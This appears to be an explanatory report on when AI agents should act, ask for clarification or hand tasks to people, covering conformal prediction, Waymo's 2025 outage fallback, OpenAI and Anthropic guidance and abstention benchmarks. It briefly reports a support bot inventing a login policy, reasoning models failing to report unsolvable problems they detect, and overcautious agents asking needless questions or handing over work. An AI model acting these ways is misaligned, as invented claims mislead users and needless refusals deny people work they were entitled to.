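|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | n/a | 5,000 |
| The 250 it is most confident about | 2 | 25% | 0.8% | 3,950 |
| The top 500 | 12 | 50% | 2.4% | 3,700 |
| The top 750 | 37 | 75% | 4.9% | 4,950 |
| All 1,000 | 112 | 100% | 11.2% | 11,200 |

The best of these cut-offs is 50% coverage. Raising coverage to 75% adds a third group of 250 tasks, which contains 25 errors. That is a rate of 10%, twice what Chow's rule allows here. A developer who looked only at the risk column might still choose 75%, because the low error rate on the first 500 tasks brings the average down to 4.9%, just under the 5% limit.

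The curve depends only on how the agent ranks its tasks by confidence, so recalibration that preserves the ranking does not change it. If confidence is unrelated to success, the curve is flat, and handing over the least confident half of the tasks lowers the number of errors but not the error rate.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a support bot sorts messages into refunds, exchanges and repairs by giving each option a probability, and its developer will tolerate sets that miss the right option 20% of the time.

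1. She collects nine past messages and labels each with its right option.
2. For each message, she subtracts the probability that the bot gave to the right option from 1. A high score means that the bot thought the right option unlikely. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90.
3. She multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth score, 0.62. (She would round a fraction up.)
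4. For each new message, the bot keeps every option that would score 0.62 or less, meaning every option with a probability of at least 0.38.

If the bot assigns probabilities of 0.85 to refund, 0.10 to exchange and 0.05 to repair, it keeps only refund and can proceed. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, it keeps both refund and exchange and should ask which the customer wants. If they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, it keeps none of them, which is also a reason to get help.

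The guarantee follows from counting. If the new message comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It ranks in the first eight with probability 8/10, and whenever it does, the set contains the right option. This holds even if the bot's probabilities are poorly calibrated. An overconfident bot gives the right option a low probability whenever it is wrong, which raises the cut-off score and makes the sets larger.

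Nine messages are too few for a stricter guarantee. At 95%, step 3 would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the bot would have to keep every option. The developer needs at least 19 messages before the bot can exclude any option with a 95% guarantee.

The 80% applies to all messages together, including those on which the bot asks. Suppose that out of 100 messages, the bot asks about 40, always with the right option in the set, and acts alone on 60 and gets 40 of those right. The sets contain the right option 80% of the time, but the bot is wrong in a third of the cases it handles alone. A company that wants to limit unsupervised errors has to measure them separately.

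### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, if someone says to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, both options may remain, and the robot asks which bowl the person means.

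A robot could satisfy any guarantee by asking about everything, so the method also tries to keep the sets small enough that the robot asks no more often than the guarantee requires.

KnowNo's guarantee about completed tasks depends on three assumptions. The right step has to be among the model's proposals, the person has to answer correctly, and the new situation has to come from the same distribution as the examples used for calibration. The third is the hardest for an agent to satisfy. Suppose the shop with the support bot starts selling subscriptions, and 30% of its messages are now requests to cancel one. None of the bot's three options is right for those messages. Even if the 80% guarantee still holds for the other messages, the sets contain the right option only 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the time, and the calculation doesn't detect the change.

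An agent can also change its own situation. After a robot rearranges a kitchen, it takes its next instruction in a kitchen unlike those in the calibration examples. In long tasks, a guarantee for one step doesn't cover the whole task. If each prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the right action and misses are independent, all the sets in a ten-step task contain the right action only about 60% of the time. Developers can calibrate on whole tasks instead, but then each example takes a complete run to collect. Some later versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold in response to errors, which works only if somebody notices and reports them.

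Rule gaps are therefore difficult for this method. It handles familiar kinds of ambiguity well, such as which of two bowls on a counter a person means, but a situation the designers never foresaw probably has no counterpart in the calibration data.

### Fallbacks designed in advance

An agent that decides not to continue still has to do something, and engineers of self-driving cars plan for this in advance. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" for the response when the automated system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The aim is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over, while a level 4 car must be able to reach this state by itself.

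An agent that has sent only one of two paired payments needs a designed fallback, which might reverse the first payment, lock the account and notify a named person.

Cursor's bot improvised a fallback when it invented a login policy. An improvised reply can suit its situation better than a canned one, but nobody has tested it, and it may look exactly like normal output. Engineers can test a designed fallback hundreds of times before they need it and make it easy to recognise. A designed fallback can still fail if they tested it under the wrong conditions.

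That appears to have happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed several of the cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

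The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for a "confirmation check" before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for a reply on already congested streets, which made the congestion worse.

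Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the delays, but such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose a support team normally gets 10 requests a minute and can answer 40. If an outage raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for handing over, which is reasonable for a single car on an ordinary day. When a fleet asks for help at once, each request delays the others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also took down cellular networks, and treats the incident as a warning about cars that lose contact with their remote human helpers. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the phone network. Under either explanation, a fallback that relies on remote staff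 is least reliable in a disaster, when the most cars need it.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

Computers that lose a connection often wait a random time before they retry, so that they don't all retry at once and overload the server. Random delays would have helped Waymo only with a short burst of requests. In a long outage, the cars would keep sending more requests than the staff could answer, even if they spaced them evenly.

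To address this, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional outages, so that a car approaching a dark signal already has the likely explanation and can cross more decisively. During the outage, the company also paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking at the kerb, unlike stopping in a traffic lane, keeps the road open for fire engines.

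Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Testing one car at one dark junction wouldn't provide that proof, because the failure came from many cars requesting help at once.

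### What developers tell their models to do

Developers of language models can't write a fallback for every task, so they publish general guidance. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

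*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the updated spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which fails users in the cases they didn't foresee, where they most need the model's abilities. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because the model then replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user.

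A model may sometimes fill in a missing fact. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model can assume that these still matter if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. This does much less harm than presenting the same guess as a fact.

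In other examples, the model needs to ask a question. One user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should check with the user before placing the order, rather than ignore the allergy or silently add a note about it for the restaurant.

Agents get stricter limits, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. In one example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, an agent booking a business trip may not exceed its $4,000 budget or 24-hour limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

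Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should "default to inaction" when two "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override, conflict. This resembles a minimal risk condition and has the same weakness, since doing nothing can also cause harm. An update in August 2026 added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and clarified what models should do about false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

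Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. The version published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, and Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing, but Anthropic doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe. On long tasks, it wants Claude to avoid losing time to waiting where it can, such as by asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. If Claude can't find a way to do a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard.

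These documents describe the companies' aims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. In earlier tests by OpenAI, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Those tests covered only text conversations, so they don't measure how agents with tools behave in situations their guidance doesn't cover.

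### Fixed defaults or judgement

The main argument for fixed defaults is that people can predict and test them. OpenAI made this case in its 2025 Spec, arguing that a model could in theory work out many answers from general principles, but that doing so each time would be impractical and make its behaviour harder to predict. For example, a company can check in advance that its payment software blocks every transfer above $5,000, but not what an agent will do when it relies on its own judgement.

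A limit enforced by ordinary software still holds when the agent finds a persuasive reason to ignore it. An agent that has spent an hour on a failing task may well find such a reason, and the people who set the limit won't be there to dispute it.

The argument for judgement is that a default fits only the cases its author imagined. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. In an example from the new version, a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. According to Clubic, the model should check before ordering a chocolate fondant but should order cupcakes for a child's class without asking. A filter that blocked all cakes would wrongly block the cupcake order.

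The examples make judgement look easier than it is. thezvi objects that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In the airline fee example, nearly everyone agrees that the model shouldn't invent a death, but that doesn't help it decide what to do for a traveller whose great-aunt died last month and who may or may not qualify.

Giving each agent more judgement might not prevent a failure like Waymo's, because copies of one model share their judgement as well as their rules. Most of them may make the same mistake in the same situation.

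Chow's rule suggests that a fixed rule to stop or ask loses little where errors are very harmful or hard to reverse, because the threshold for answering is so high that an agent will rarely have good enough evidence to pass it. It also suggests that an agent can guess, and say that it is guessing, where errors are minor and visible, since stopping would do more harm than it prevents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar balance, in which agents fill in missing details themselves but carefully control the effects of their actions on the world. The agent still has to recognise that something is missing, and many models have done that badly.

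### Whether models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline to give a definite answer when they should. It tested 20 leading models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have unknown answers, leave out necessary details, rest on false premises, or depend on outdated information or personal opinion.

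Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Extra reasoning training lowered models' abstention rate by 24% on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. A likely reason is that the usual right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for pointing out that a problem has no answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examines why reasoning models fail in this way and reports that they internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often don't abstain when a problem is unsolvable. If so, much of the failure comes from not reporting a gap the model has detected. That would also help explain why the status line worked so well in the bank-balance study.

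The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. AA-Omniscience covers newer models, but it doesn't include questions with false premises or missing details, so it can't show whether these weaknesses remain.

### Whether agents ask when they should

When a user's request is incomplete, asking for the missing detail is usually more useful than declining the request. Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that a single confidence score is a poor guide to when an agent should ask. An agent should proceed carefully if it is unsure because the task is hard, but ask if it is unsure because the user said "find me a shirt" without giving a size.

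His method makes the agent report two numbers at each step. The agent first rates how incomplete the request is, using a scale with 0 (only one interpretation is correct), 0.5 (at least one detail is open) and 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and states its confidence in it. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and simulated household chores, with up to 100 of each per model. He made half the requests incomplete by deleting details such as a colour, or by changing a chore to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. The table gives the share of incomplete requests that each agent asked about, and the share of its questions that were about incomplete requests.

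| Model | Chores: incomplete requests it asked about | Chores: questions it needed to ask | Shopping: incomplete requests it asked about | Shopping: questions it needed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48.4% | 93.8% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 92.9% | 59.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.9% | 73.7% | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.2% | 56.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.9% | 71.4% | 25.5% | 24.5% |

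On the chore tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked unnecessary questions but missed half of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek caught nearly all of them, but about four in ten of its questions were unnecessary. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones.

Matsnev combines the two percentages into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where *R* is the first share and *P* the second. Averaged over the five models, his method's F1 was 0.68 on the chores, 73% higher than that of an agent with a single confidence score, and 0.46 on the shopping. An agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67 (P = 0.5, R = 1), which is only slightly below the method's average on the chores and above its average on the shopping.

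Plain accuracy, the share of requests that the agent correctly treated as complete or incomplete, is easier to interpret. The five models average 68% on the chores and 49% on the shopping, where random guessing would score 50%. The shopping may be harder partly because a request that doesn't mention a colour can look complete. A customer who writes "a jacket under $50" might want a particular colour or might not care, and the wording is the same either way.

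### The price of too many questions

An agent with a lower threshold for asking catches more incomplete requests but also asks more needless questions. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so that the agent no longer had to ask about a request with one open detail, GPT-5.1 nearly stopped asking about chores. The share of incomplete requests it caught fell from 48.4% to 3.7%, and its success rate fell from 46% to 31%. After the same change, DeepSeek still caught nearly all the incomplete requests and asked fewer needless questions, and its success rate rose from 23% to 35%. With so few tasks per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that developers have to set the threshold separately for each model.

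The instructions for judging uncertainty may also distract the agent from its task. Across all the models and benchmarks, average success was 28.6% when the agent reported one confidence score, 27.8% when it also kept its earlier scores in view, and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. Matsnev calls this distraction "capability dilution" and describes agents that debated at length whether a request was complete and then gave little thought to the action. The averages are weak evidence for it, because each comes from about 2,500 runs and has a margin of error of nearly two points. But he reports a much larger fall on simulations of 11 real websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

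Overcautious agents also cost money. If a developer keeps the original costs of 100 for an error and 5 for a hand-over but sets the threshold at 99%, the agent will hand over a task on which it is 97% sure. That costs 5, while answering would cost 3 on average. Over 10,000 such tasks the company loses 20,000, but nobody is likely to complain, because no single hand-over looks like a mistake, whereas an overconfident agent's errors anger customers.

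Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them correct, may start approving them without reading. Suppose reviewers catch only half of the agent's errors. A review then costs 5 plus half the expected cost of acting alone, and is worthwhile only when the agent is less than 90% sure. Reviewers might catch more errors if the agent sent them fewer, harder cases instead of everything, provided it can tell which cases are hard.
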